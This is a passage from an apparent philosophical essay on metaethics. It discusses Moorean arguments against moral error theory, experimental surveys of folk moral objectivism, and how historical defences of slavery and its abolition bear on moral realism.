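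Scarfone's standard for dialogical support is also unclear. It requires that someone have "no reason" to suspect that a rival view is true. If this means no reason at all, few interesting beliefs would meet it. If it means no compelling reason, as Scarfone suggests, Mooreans will say that they meet the standard, because premises much less credible than "slavery is wrong" do not compel anyone to give it up. They may not ignore the error theorist's case, but they may judge it too weak. Scarfone is still right that they cannot treat the initial appearance as fixed once an error theorist has offered a serious explanation of it.

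### Olson's evolutionary explanation

Olson offers such an explanation. He thinks that natural selection favoured people who returned favours, kept agreements, punished offenders and looked after their relatives. People are often tempted to do otherwise, and moral talk helps to stop them. Most people are also distressed to see others suffer, and this distress leads them to believe that harming the innocent is wrong. This explanation doesn't require anything to actually be wrong. It could explain why descriptions of a slave auction horrify us, although something about our upbringing must explain why that horror now extends to slavery as an institution.

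Sampson replies that philosophers are deadlocked over whether a realist may assume some moral truths, for instance that pain is bad or that survival is good, when explaining how evolution could have led us to true moral beliefs. A realist who may assume them can say that evolution gave us fairly reliable starting points and that reflection has corrected the rest. Without that assumption, the realist's prospects are much worse. Sampson concludes that the debunker's case is too tenuous to overcome the moral judgement's much greater initial plausibility. In his dissertation, *Metaethical Mooreanism*, Fuqua likewise describes what an evolutionary debunker needs as a "bloated conjunction" of controversial claims.

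Deadlock is a problem for the Moorean too. If experts are evenly divided about whether Olson's kind of explanation succeeds, neither side is entitled to much confidence. In the invented example, suppose that debunking has an even chance of working, and that the judgement that slavery is wrong deserves a credence of 0.5 if it works and 0.99 if it doesn't. The judgement then starts with a credence of about 0.75, which the four premises for error theory reduce to about 0.5. If the chance that debunking works is one in five, the judgement ends up at about 0.74. The real figures are unknown, but Sampson needs good reason to think that debunking fails, and the fact that it is controversial is not enough.

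### Reasons for belief

Sampson has another reply, which gets around Olson's explanation. Olson denies that there are irreducibly normative reasons of any sort, including reasons to believe things. So we can argue against him without mentioning morality:

1. If my vivid memory of eating toast for breakfast is a reason to believe that I ate toast, there is at least one normative truth.
2. My vivid memory is a reason to believe it.
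3. So there is at least one normative truth.

Evolution does not explain away the claim about toast so easily. According to Olson, moral talk helps to control people who are tempted to cheat or harm one another. But people are not often tempted to believe what they know their evidence counts against, so there was little need for a similar device to control belief. Distress at the suffering of others also does not explain why anyone thinks that memories are reasons.

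If the argument works, it considerably weakens Olson's case. He could hardly keep calling irreducibly normative favouring queer if memories irreducibly favour beliefs. But the argument removes only one objection to moral facts. Someone might reject them for other reasons, so it doesn't show that slavery is wrong.

An error theorist can also question what the claim about toast means. Perhaps calling a memory a reason only means that it makes something likely, which is not an irreducibly normative claim. Sampson answers that error theorists about reasons for belief cannot say this, because they hold that people who make such judgements attribute irreducible normativity. That is true of Olson and Streumer. But Joyce's error theory covers only morality, so an error theorist like him can accept this reading of "reason" and still deny that slavery is wrong.

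### Whether error theory is impossible to believe

Streumer's reply to the Moorean argument is the strangest. His own error theory covers all normative judgements, and he argues that nobody can believe it:

1. Anyone who believes the theory believes that it implies that there is no reason to believe it.
2. People cannot fail to believe what they think their own beliefs imply.
3. So anyone who believes the theory believes that there is no reason to believe it.
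4. People cannot believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it.
5. So nobody can believe the theory.

Streumer doesn't regard our inability to believe error theory as a defect, since a theory can be true even if nobody can believe it. He thinks this inability also explains why "slavery is wrong" seems so much more credible than error theory, because we can believe only the claim about slavery.

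Sampson objects that this explains too little. If I can't believe error theory, that explains why I don't believe it, but not why I'm nearly certain that burning someone alive for light to read by is wrong. I could be unable to believe error theory and still have no opinion about that, or only a weak one.

Streumer could say instead that once people see that his premises lead to a conclusion they cannot believe, they will find fault with one of the premises, whatever its merits. This may be partly true, but many of the objections to his principle about properties come from geometry, where nobody has a motive to avoid error theory.

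Sampson also points out that, by Streumer's own account, people *can* believe an error theory that covers only morality. So we can use the Moorean argument against that theory first. If some moral judgement is true, then some normative judgement is true, so Streumer's wider theory is false too. We never have to compare anything with a theory that is impossible to believe. To resist this argument, Streumer would need a different explanation of why the moral judgement seems so credible, and would probably have to borrow Olson's.

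Kalf suggests a more ordinary explanation: people favour familiar and comforting views. Most of us would be upset to learn that slavery is not wrong. Sampson, following later work by Huemer, replies that error theory has its comforts too. Some philosophers pride themselves on a hard-headed view of the world, some enjoy debunking what others cherish, and some might be relieved to owe nothing to the poor. Sampson thinks these motives exactly offset the motives for rejecting error theory, which is hard to believe, since far more people have a stake in the wrongness of slavery than in the queerness of moral facts. Still, neither side is free of motives, and listing them will not settle the matter.

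### Whether every theory has intolerable consequences

In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, Cowie concedes that conflicting with our firmest moral judgements counts against error theory. He replies that every rival theory also conflicts with some of them.

One of Cowie's examples is the trolley problem. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to one where it will kill one. But they think it is wrong to push a large man in front of the trolley to stop it, or to cut up a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. Frances Kamm has produced the most detailed principle to explain these judgements. Roughly, killing a few to save more is permissible if the act that kills is the very act that saves, or if the killing is a "noncausal flip-side" of the saving, but not if the deaths are a means of saving the others.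 Kagan objects that this distinction does not look morally important. Cowie concludes that anyone who believes in moral truths must accept either that a seemingly irrelevant distinction matters a great deal, or that we should push the large man and cut up the healthy one.

His other example is population ethics and related puzzles about value. Compared with a day of torture, a very slightly milder pain that lasts many times as long seems worse. If we keep making the pain a little milder and much longer, each step seems to make things worse, until the pain is only a mosquito bite that itches for an immensely long time. If "worse than" carries over from step to step, the bite is worse than the torture, which seems absurd. Larry Temkin, who devised this sequence, showed that we have to give up at least one of three seemingly obvious claims. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved similar results about populations.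 One result is that five plausible principles cannot all be true, including the principle that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other.

An error theorist rejects all these claims and does not have to replace them. Cowie argues that other philosophers have to accept some positive moral claim that is appalling or absurd. He grants that error theory's moral consequences may be "a bit worse" than those of its rivals, but he thinks its advantages in metaphysics and elsewhere can make up for this.

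Cowie admits that one reply succeeds against him. A realist can say that the paradoxes show that *our* moral opinions are inconsistent, and that some consistent set of moral claims is still true. Error theory conflicts with every such set. Cowie answers that people are really troubled by losing particular convictions, such as that the Holocaust was wrong, rather than by an abstract conflict with whatever the moral truths may be.

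Kahn (2025), in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, uses this point about particular convictions against Cowie. A stranger will readily agree that the Holocaust was wrong, but will need to hear one of Arrhenius's principles more than once to follow it. People ordinarily make few judgements about such principles or the details of trolley cases, so Kahn thinks that conflicts with them count for far less than a conflict with the conviction that the Holocaust was wrong. Kahn adds that most people have no opinion about Kamm's distinction, which is different from thinking it irrelevant, and that the failure of one principle would not show that all the others must fail.

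Kahn also finds a slip in Cowie's logic. If we reject the claim that a much milder pain can never be worse than a severe one, however long it lasts, it follows only that *some* much milder pain could be worse if it lasted long enough, not that *every* one could. This is correct, but it helps a realist less than Kahn suggests. A realist who keeps the other two claims in Temkin's puzzle must still conclude, through the sequence of steps, that a mosquito bite that lasted long enough would be worse than torture. Kahn answers that such a result should make us doubt those abstract claims as well.

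He then argues that error theory is worse even if Cowie is right about the paradoxes. An error theorist rejects every moral claim, so he rejects whatever a realist has to reject, and a great many others. Cowie had replied that a realist must also *accept* terrible claims, for example that pushing the man is permissible. Kahn answers that an error theorist has to accept a matching claim, that pushing the man is not impermissible. On top of that, he has to accept that it is not true that the Holocaust was wrong, which a realist never does. (One of Kahn's illustrations misfires. As an example of what error theorists must accept, he gives the claim that killing people in gas chambers is *not permissible*, which realists accept too. He presumably meant "not impermissible".)

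The two claims match less closely than Kahn's argument requires. Someone who says that pushing the man is permissible licenses the act, whereas an error theorist who says that it is neither permissible nor impermissible licenses nothing, and the error theorist's claim is easier to accept. So Cowie can fairly say that the worst things a realist might have to accept differ in kind from anything in error theory.

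Kahn's argument about weight does not depend on the matching and is harder to answer. The paradoxes prove that at least one moral claim that seems obvious is false, which is a reason to trust moral intuition a little less in general. But "slavery is wrong" is not among the claims that conflict. A philosopher who doesn't know which of Arrhenius's five principles to give up can divide his doubt among them without becoming less sure that slavery is wrong.

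## Experiments on whether ordinary people think morality is objective

Enoch expects that nearly everyone who tries his tests will find that they think morality is objective. Most philosophers make a similar prediction, including many who deny that morality is objective. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) quotes Michael Smith's view that ordinary people believe moral questions have correct answers, made correct by objective moral facts, and attributes the same view of ordinary people to Mackie and Blackburn.

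Moral realists have argued that if nearly everyone takes morality to be a matter of objective truth, we should presume that it is unless we have a good reason not to. Pölzler and Wright (2019) object in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that philosophers who argue this way have offered no solid evidence of how morality seems to people. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tried to find out, mostly by asking people whether both sides of a moral disagreement can be right and whether moral truths depend on what anyone thinks.

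### Calling a moral statement true

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates a list of 26 statements about ethics, facts, social conventions and matters of taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each one, from 1 to 6, and then classified it as true, false or "an opinion or attitude".

The experimenter then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about, two of them ethical, and said that someone else had disagreed with each one. The student could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, that the student might be the mistaken one, or something else. A student who said that a statement was true and that the other person was mistaken scored 3 for objectivism. A student who gave only one of these answers scored 2, and one who gave neither scored 1.

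The average objectivity scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethical statements, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for tastes. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (Beebe and Sackris, 2016) also found that people treat ethics as almost as objective as physical fact and far more objective than taste, although younger people did so less than older people.

The average for ethics hides large differences between moral issues. In a second experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked 76 students whether there can be a correct answer, instead of having them choose between truth and opinion. The table gives results for five ethical statements and, in the last row, one they classed as a convention. The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment.

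| Statement | Agreement (1–6) | Called it true | Said there can be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious racial discrimination is wrong | 5.86 | 54% | 79% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Giving much of one's income away anonymously is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |
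| Driving through a red light is wrong | 5.54 | 80% | 86% |

The students agreed more strongly that racial discrimination is wrong than that Boston is further north than Los Angeles. But nearly half called the statement about discrimination an opinion, while 98% called the one about Boston true. Hardly any of them thought there was a truth about whether abortion is permissible, though on balance they agreed that it is. In the second experiment, only 9 of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements when asked whether each had a correct answer.

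People who felt strongly about an ethical statement tended to be more objectivist about it, with correlations of 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. But strong feeling alone did not make the students objectivist, since they agreed just as firmly with some statements of taste and still called them opinions. Religious students also scored higher for objectivism. The 12 who based their ethics on God, and who did not think there could definitely be right and wrong without God, averaged 2.95, while students who did not base their ethics on God averaged 2.43.

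In the second experiment, 70% of the responses about ethical disagreement were fully objectivist, with the student saying that there was a correct answer and that the other person was surely mistaken. The experimenters had chosen convictions that the students held strongly, so this figure overstates how objectivist the students were about ethics as a whole.

Students could call a judgement true, and think that there is a correct answer, without accepting independence. More of them called it true that driving through a red light is wrong than said the same about racial discrimination. Yet presumably few thought that drivers would have to stop at red lights in a world that had never adopted them as a signal.

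According to Beebe, Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people treat a moral statement as more objective when they believe that others agree with it. People also treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise of good deeds. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols (2020) argue that the effect of agreement is partly a reasonable use of evidence, because people infer from wide agreement that a claim is true universally and not just relatively. If so, some people who think it is objectively true that slavery is wrong think so because everyone around them agrees, and they would have had less reason to think so in a society divided about slavery.

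### Disagreeing with a Mamilon

Goodwin and Darley's students probably pictured the person who disagreed with them as someone like themselves. Sarkissian and colleagues thought this might explain the objectivist answers. If two people in New York disagree about whether January is a winter month, one of them must be wrong. But anyone who says so can also accept that January is a summer month in Australia.

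The researchers asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about two crimes. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. The students imagined that a classmate thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that "at least one of them must be wrong". For some students, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship who wants the universe to contain as many equilateral pentagons as possible.

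Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The students were fairly sure that someone was wrong when both people came from their own college, undecided when one was a Mamilon, and inclined to say that both could be right when one was a Pentar. A group of 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though the differences were only just statistically significant. When 61 students in South Carolina saw all three cases side by side, their averages were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they apparently thought it right to treat the cases differently.

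In a further experiment, some students read that Horace and Dylan were American and others that they were Algerian. This made no overall difference to the students' answers, which depended instead on the culture of the person judging the crime. If the students were relativists, they were closer to speaker relativism than to agent relativism, under which the criminal's culture should have mattered most.

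Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that the students were not relativists. The story about the knife leaves out a lot, so a student might suppose that the Mamilon thought the stabbing was a ritual the victim had consented to, or the punishment of a criminal. The classmate and the Mamilon would then be judging different acts, and both could be right even if morality is objective.

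Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants what they had assumed about how the Mamilon and the Pentar understood the act. The answers supported their suspicion. They then changed the design to address these misunderstandings and, in another study, varied how well the extraterrestrial could understand the harm. Rates of objectivism were high again. They conclude that people who see a harmful act as unjust regard it as objectively wrong.

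This is a serious objection to the original result, especially for the Pentar, whose opinion about killing children may hardly seem like a moral opinion. It would matter less in a dispute about slavery. A planter might have had false beliefs about the people he owned, but nobody would suppose he had mistaken slavery for some other practice.

### Explaining the theories first

Someone who says that Sam or the classmate must be wrong could still be a cultural relativist, since the two belong to the same culture. Pölzler and Wright wanted to let people express their views in more detail. They first explained the difference between moral judgements and claims about the nature of morality, and tested whether people understood it. They then offered answers corresponding to realism, two kinds of relativism, error theory and expressivism.

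The researchers recruited 172 Americans, some online and some from the College of Charleston, and excluded 55 for reasons such as rushing or copying their explanations from Wikipedia. The survey took the remaining 117 about 45 minutes. In one task, participants chose the theory of morality that seemed right to them, and in another they said what morality is most like.

| Position | Choosing a theory | Choosing a comparison |
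|---|---|---|
| Moral facts are independent of what anybody thinks | 20% | 10% (science or mathematics) |
| Moral facts depend on God's will | 12% | 11% (religion) |
| Moral facts depend on what most people in a culture think | 27% | 46% (social conventions) |
| Moral facts depend on what individuals think | 7% | 28% (personal taste) |
| People try to state moral facts, but there are none | 4% | 3% (superstition) |
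| People only express feelings or attitudes | 30% | 3% (exclamations) |

The first theory on the list comes very close to independence. Under it, a wrong act would still be wrong even if "the majority of the members of your culture" thought otherwise. Only a fifth of participants chose it. Those who chose God's will could also say that human approval makes no difference, and including them brings the total to about a third. Fewer participants chose error theory than any other theory.

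Participants also considered disagreements about particular issues. They first imagined two people from the same culture disagreeing. Those who said that one was right and the other wrong then imagined the disagreement between people from different cultures, each of whom held the majority view in their own culture. For racial discrimination, 41% of the answers changed to "both people are right" at this second stage, and only 2% counted as realist. The share of realist answers was 14% for abortion and highest, at 28%, for the claim that men who violently punish their children are cruel.

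People were less realist about racial discrimination than about abortion, which is surprising because Goodwin and Darley had found a large difference in the other direction. The wording may partly explain this, since participants read that discriminating against a qualified applicant because of race is *not* wrong, and then had to think about someone who denied this. The survey also included nothing as extreme as murder, rape or slavery.

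Much of the gap between this study and earlier ones comes from how Pölzler and Wright counted the answers. Earlier researchers had counted people as realists if they said that one of two people from the same culture who disagreed must be wrong. When Pölzler and Wright did the same, the share of realist answers on particular issues rose from 11% to 40%.

Some participants may also have been answering a question about where people get their moral opinions, rather than whether morality is objective. One wrote that morality depends on "a person's personal opinion and the culture they grew up in". Pölzler and Wright take this as a sign of relativism, but Enoch could agree with it if the participant meant only that people's moral opinions come from these sources.

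### Progress, knowledge and error

Realists can reply that they never meant to predict the results of a survey. David Brink, who uses the argument from how morality seems, says he is concerned with what moral thought and practice presuppose, whatever people say when asked about realism. For example, people talk as if societies can make moral progress and individuals can make moral mistakes.

Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, surveyed 409 people online, nearly all of them American, about whether morality is objective. They asked whether people can be morally mistaken about an objective truth, only about their own or their culture's beliefs, or not at all. They asked similar questions about progress and knowledge. When the questions were about morality in general, 45% to 48% of answers were objectivist, compared with 78% to 84% for science. When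 the questions were about particular moral statements, only 28% to 34% were. The researchers also surveyed 99 philosophers and philosophy students, asking them to set their theories aside, and they did not give mostly objectivist answers either.

The answers about science make these figures hard to interpret. The scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is north of Miami and that water is H2O. People accepted that someone could be objectively mistaken about them in only 46% of answers. They almost certainly didn't think that the shape of the earth depends on their culture. Some may have meant that the matter is too obvious for anyone to get wrong.

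The same could be true of morality. One of the nine moral statements was that selling children on the internet is wrong. Someone completely sure of this might say that nobody could be mistaken about it, or that there is no room for progress. In the study, his certainty would then count as evidence against objectivism.

### What the answers can show

The sentence "at least one of them must be wrong" does not separate the metaethical theories very well. When one person calls an act wrong and another calls it permissible, error theorists, Blackburn and agent relativists can all agree with the sentence, while speaker relativists and followers of Ayer are the main ones who would reject it. So people who agree with it accept something like the claim of conflict, but may not accept independence.

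Researchers who study how children learn morality have come closer to testing independence by asking whether an act would still be wrong in a place where everybody thinks it isn't. Sousa and colleagues point out that a subjectivist can say yes, because he condemns the act everywhere from his own point of view. An expressivist can say yes too. A yes therefore shows that someone affirms independence in ordinary speech, which is what the claim requires, but not that he believes in the kind of moral facts robust realists describe.

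People who say that neither side in a moral disagreement has to be mistaken may only mean that both sides have sensible reasons. Sarkissian and colleagues tested this possibility with 90 students at Duke University. Some rated whether at least one of two conflicting beliefs must be incorrect, and others rated whether at least one person must lack good reason for his belief. One pair of moral opinions concerned a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday. For comparison, the students considered disagreements such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter.

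| | Moral cases | Non-moral cases |
|---|---|---|
| At least one belief must be incorrect | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| At least one person must lack good reason | 4.4 | 3.0 |

In the moral cases, students readily allowed that both beliefs could be correct but were much less willing to allow that both people had good reasons. This counts against the idea that they were talking only about evidence, because then they should have been equally generous about both questions. But perhaps some of them avoided the word "incorrect" because it sounded intolerant.

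In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) propose that people take sides on whether morality is objective partly to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. In their experiments, participants thought relativists more tolerant and empathic than objectivists and rated their moral character higher, but thought objectivists more serious about morality. When participants had to answer to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, they changed their answers to suit that person. But simply telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. So people know what impression these answers make, but nobody has yet shown that this knowledge explains their ordinary answers.

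A more basic worry is that people may not understand the questions, or may have no view to report. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants do not interpret the questions as researchers intend. According to Pölzler and colleagues, almost half of the people in that study took talk of moral objectivity to mean subjectivism or to concern differences in what people actually believe.

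Training reduces such misunderstandings, but it doesn't seem to reveal a stable view. In Pölzler and Wright's survey, 30% of participants chose the theory that people only express attitudes, but 3% thought that morality is like exclamations. While 7% chose the theory that moral facts depend on individuals, 47% gave the matching answer when they considered two people who disagreed. Of the 117 participants, 18 took the same position in all four general tasks that offered a full range of theories. Pölzler and Wright suggest that people may form opinions on these matters only when someone makes them reflect. In *Aspects of Folk Morality*, Sarkissian describes ordinary commitments about the status of morality as "woolier than most philosophers have assumed".

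Nearly all the lay participants in these studies were students at American universities or Americans who take surveys online for money. The Singaporean participants were also students. We therefore can't infer much from these results about what most people in the world think.

### Asking about slavery

In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo (2014) asked directly about slavery. They recruited 384 Americans online and asked each about disagreement over one assigned issue, which was slavery, votes for women or same-sex marriage. Those assigned slavery imagined that a friend thought it was wrong and that Allison, an ordinary student from their town, thought it was not. They also imagined the friend disagreeing with Jessica, who lived in the eighteenth-century United States, where most people accepted slavery. For each disagreement, they rated how strongly they agreed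 that at least one of the two people must be wrong.

All participants also rated, for each of the three issues, whether the change, such as the end of slavery, was a good thing and whether statements like "slavery is not morally wrong" are better described as true or false, or as opinions.

| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Slavery | Votes for women | Same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was, or would be, a good thing (7 = definitely agree) | 6.70 | 6.63 | 5.15 |
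| At least one of the two must be wrong (7 = definitely agree) | 4.99 | 4.90 | 4.30 |
| True or false, or an opinion (1 = true or false, 7 = opinion) | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.91 |

People were more objectivist about slavery than about same-sex marriage on both measures. But their average agreement that someone must be wrong about slavery was only one point above the neutral answer of 4, though almost all of them agreed that its end was good. Their average rating of whether the statement about slavery is true or false, or an opinion, was close to the middle of the scale. The ratings varied so much that many people must have answered near one end or the other. Evidently, many people who were glad that slavery ended regarded its wrongness as a matter of opinion.

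The historical setting made little difference. Across the three issues, average agreement that someone must be wrong fell from 4.84 for a present-day disagreement to 4.62 for one with someone from the past. The two ratings were closely correlated, so people who thought that Allison or the friend must be wrong usually thought the same about Jessica and the friend. These results give some support to reach, since most people in Jessica's society accepted slavery. But Uttich and colleagues did not ask about a world in which *everyone* approves of slavery, so their results do not directly measure independence.

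Participants also tended to agree that there has been moral progress on slavery (average 5.54). They were less willing to say that history tends towards a more perfect moral world (average 3.84). A relativist can also agree that there has been progress on slavery, by judging the past from his present moral framework.

The best available estimate of how many people accept independence therefore comes from questions about morality in general. About a fifth of Pölzler and Wright's participants accepted it, or about a third counting those who chose God's will. The share might well be higher for slavery, since Sousa and colleagues found high rates of objectivism about harm that people see as unjust. But the answers depend heavily on the wording, and people who give a relativist answer to one question often give a different one to the next. They seem to have no firm commitment to independence or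 to its denial. People are much surer that slavery is wrong, so a critic of relativism cannot assume that they are equally sure of independence.

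## When slavery was thought obviously acceptable

Almost all the Americans whom Uttich and colleagues surveyed were glad that slavery ended. Few free people in Britain or its colonies in 1700 would have seen much reason to end it. That year the Puritan Samuel Sewall published the first antislavery tract in America, *The Selling of Joseph*, but according to Cambridge Papers, most Christians of the time took slavery for granted. The evangelist George Whitefield condemned southern slave-owners for their cruelty but owned more than fifty slaves in Georgia. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) dates the near-worldwide consensus against slavery to the nineteenth century.

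### Natural slaves and a positive good

Aristotle defended slavery in *The Politics*, in the fourth century BC. He thought that some people can follow reason in others but have none of their own, and that such people are better off with a master, as tame animals are. He asked whether anyone is a slave by nature, and wrote that "there is no difficulty in answering this question".

But Aristotle also reported that some people held that only law makes one man a slave and another free, and that a master's rule is contrary to nature and therefore unjust. Many jurists, he wrote, detested the idea that a conqueror may enslave whoever he is strong enough to capture. Aristotle conceded that some slaves are not slaves by nature, because he thought nature aims to give slaves and free men different bodies and souls but often fails. He added that where slavery rests only on law and force, master and slave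 have no common interest.

In February 1837 the American senator John C. Calhoun defended slavery without reservation in a speech against receiving petitions from abolitionists, which Teaching American History reprints as *Slavery a Positive Good*. He argued that in every wealthy society one group had lived off the labour of another, and that an old or sick slave, among family and under a master's care, was better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, went further in *Cannibals All!* (1857). He called the slaves of the South the happiest people in the world and thought slavery would suit white labourers too.

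Opinions like Calhoun's were less traditional than they sound. According to an editor's note to *The "Positive Good" of Slavery*, another printing of Calhoun's speech, most earlier southern politicians had apologised for slavery. The historian Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes an old consensus that slavery was a tolerable evil, which broke down in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as some Protestants attacked slavery more forcefully and others defended it in more idealistic terms. In the Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says that just about every moral system has called slavery in some form "against nature", but that people also saw it as a product of civilisation and found ways to justify it.

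For much of history people did not question slavery, which is different from being sure that it was right. Those who insisted most strongly that it was right were defending it against critics. Calhoun wanted the Senate to refuse to discuss antislavery petitions, because "the most unquestionable right may be rendered doubtful" once people are free to dispute it. If confidence does depend on preventing dispute, his side's confidence was poor evidence that slavery was acceptable.

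### Whose beliefs count as ordinary

When people say that nearly everyone in the Old South accepted slavery, they usually mean nearly everyone who was free. More than half the people of Calhoun's South Carolina were slaves. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson lists ways enslaved people showed they did not accept their position. They left plantations without a pass, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. A steady stream of them escaped to the North, with no comparable movement of free workers into slavery in the South.

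A person who runs away rejects his own enslavement, but he may not think that slavery is wrong in general. Some freed slaves in ancient Rome bought slaves of their own. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, limited his claim to a man's own enslavement when he said in 1852 that there was no man alive who "does not know that slavery is wrong *for him*". Slaveholders knew it too. Calhoun began the speech in which he called slavery a positive good by warning that politicians who make concessions "are prepared to become slaves", which he considered a bad thing to be.

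Douglass and others went on to condemn the enslavement of anyone. If we count them and the people who fled or resisted, there may never have been a slave society in which everybody was confident that slavery was acceptable. In many, though, the people with power were confident of it or never had to think about it.

### Williams on necessity and distance

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought most ancient Greeks belonged to the second group. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), he argued that they regarded slavery as necessary rather than as just. Free Greeks could not imagine their kind of life without it, so they treated enslavement as terrible bad luck and seldom asked whether it was fair. Aristotle was unusual in trying to prove that slavery was just, and Williams thought defending it was worse than accepting it. He also thought that once someone asks whether slavery is just, it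 is hard not to see it as unjust, even with only the ideas the Greeks already had. He thought we have a similar attitude to some of the suffering our societies produce. We have the ideas to call it unjust, but we are unsure whether there is a workable alternative.

Williams also accepted a limited relativism, which he called the relativism of distance. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he distinguished real from notional confrontations between ways of life. A confrontation is real if we could adopt the other way of life in our actual circumstances without deceiving ourselves or losing our grip on reality. Nobody today can become a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with them is only notional. We can still call what they did right or wrong, but Williams thought there was little point in doing so.

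Williams's relativism of distance protects slaveholders from moral judgement less than one might expect. Ancient Athens is distant in his sense, but the American South is much less so, since it had newspapers, railways and elections, and abolitionists confronted it directly. Modern states have also run systems of forced labour, so a society that depends on it is still possible for us. Williams also thought that judgements about justice might apply even to distant societies, because people in the past argued about justice in terms that we still partly share.

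### Huemer on convergence

Michael Huemer, who used the Moorean argument against nihilism, thinks the change of opinion about slavery is itself evidence for moral realism. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, points out that over the last few centuries people have also turned against torture, conquest, duelling and racial segregation, and come to favour democracy and votes for women. All these changes fit a moral outlook he calls liberal, which recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion.

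Huemer argues that critics of realism cannot explain this pattern. Natural selection is much too slow, and racists did not suddenly start having fewer children in the 1960s. If cultures changed at random, they would not have moved in one direction for centuries. Even if industry made slavery less profitable, that would not explain why women got the vote.

His own explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, though bias and upbringing usually get in the way. In any generation a few people see slightly further than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but could not bring himself to tolerate atheists. Once his contemporaries' descendants had accepted his view, it was easier for someone to take the next step. Huemer doesn't think that injustice physically causes anything. He thinks it makes abolition predictable:

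1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard slavery as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The list's prediction of abolition depends mostly on the first line. If we replace that line with the claim that moral beliefs tend to become more *liberal*, and the second with the claim that slavery is illiberal, the list predicts abolition just as well without mentioning moral truth. Huemer would answer that the drift towards liberalism itself needs explaining, and that we can explain it if liberalism is true. So his argument depends on whether anything else explains the drift.

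Several things might explain these changes. They were not independent, because campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments from abolitionists, and countries imitated and pressured their neighbours. People who want to be consistent may also extend to strangers the protections they already give to friends. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* suggests that rising wealth changes values in predictable ways. Huemer objects that aristocrats were the richest people of the past and did much of the oppressing. But the post points out that rich societies can differ from poor ones in ways that rich people do not differ from their poorer neighbours. For instance, people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number.

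Huemer admits that most of us would have accepted slavery if we had grown up in the American South two hundred years ago. This seems to mean that we believe what our culture teaches, and that doing so is unreliable. Huemer replies that he believes the Earth is 4.5 billion years old because experts say so, though in most societies believing the experts would have misled him. He still knows the Earth's age, because his own society's experts used a reliable method. He thinks our culture came to oppose slavery by a reliable method too.

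The comparison shows that a belief can be knowledge even if it comes from one's culture, but not that our culture's moral method is reliable. Geologists can check one way of dating rocks against another, but Huemer's evidence that moral reform tends towards the truth is mainly that it led to liberal values, which is persuasive only to someone who already thinks those values are correct. He adds that these values go against the biases we would expect from evolution and tribal loyalty. This is some evidence for them, though a belief that avoids these biases can still be false.

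### Anderson on contention and experiment

Anderson asks how we could tell that a moral change was progress without assuming that our present view is right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes judging the process that led to the change. Medical researchers trust a drug trial more if neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug, because this removes a known source of bias. They can say this before they know the result. Similarly, we should have more confidence in moral opinions that people reach after correcting for the biases of power, though Anderson adds that this does not guarantee their truth.

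Powerful people easily mistake their interests for what is right. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells Anderson's example of John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace". As the captain of a slave ship, he raped, tortured and killed captives, and although he was deeply religious, he had no scruples about it. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

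Anderson thinks that argument alone seldom corrects this sort of bias, even in people who oppose slavery. The French philosopher Condorcet argued that slavery violated people's rights, but he wanted to end it so gradually that many slaves would have waited decades for their freedom. Yet he wanted women to have their rights at once. Anderson thinks contention works better than argument alone. Contention includes petitions, sugar boycotts, published testimony, escapes and other acts that make it hard for powerful people to carry on as usual.

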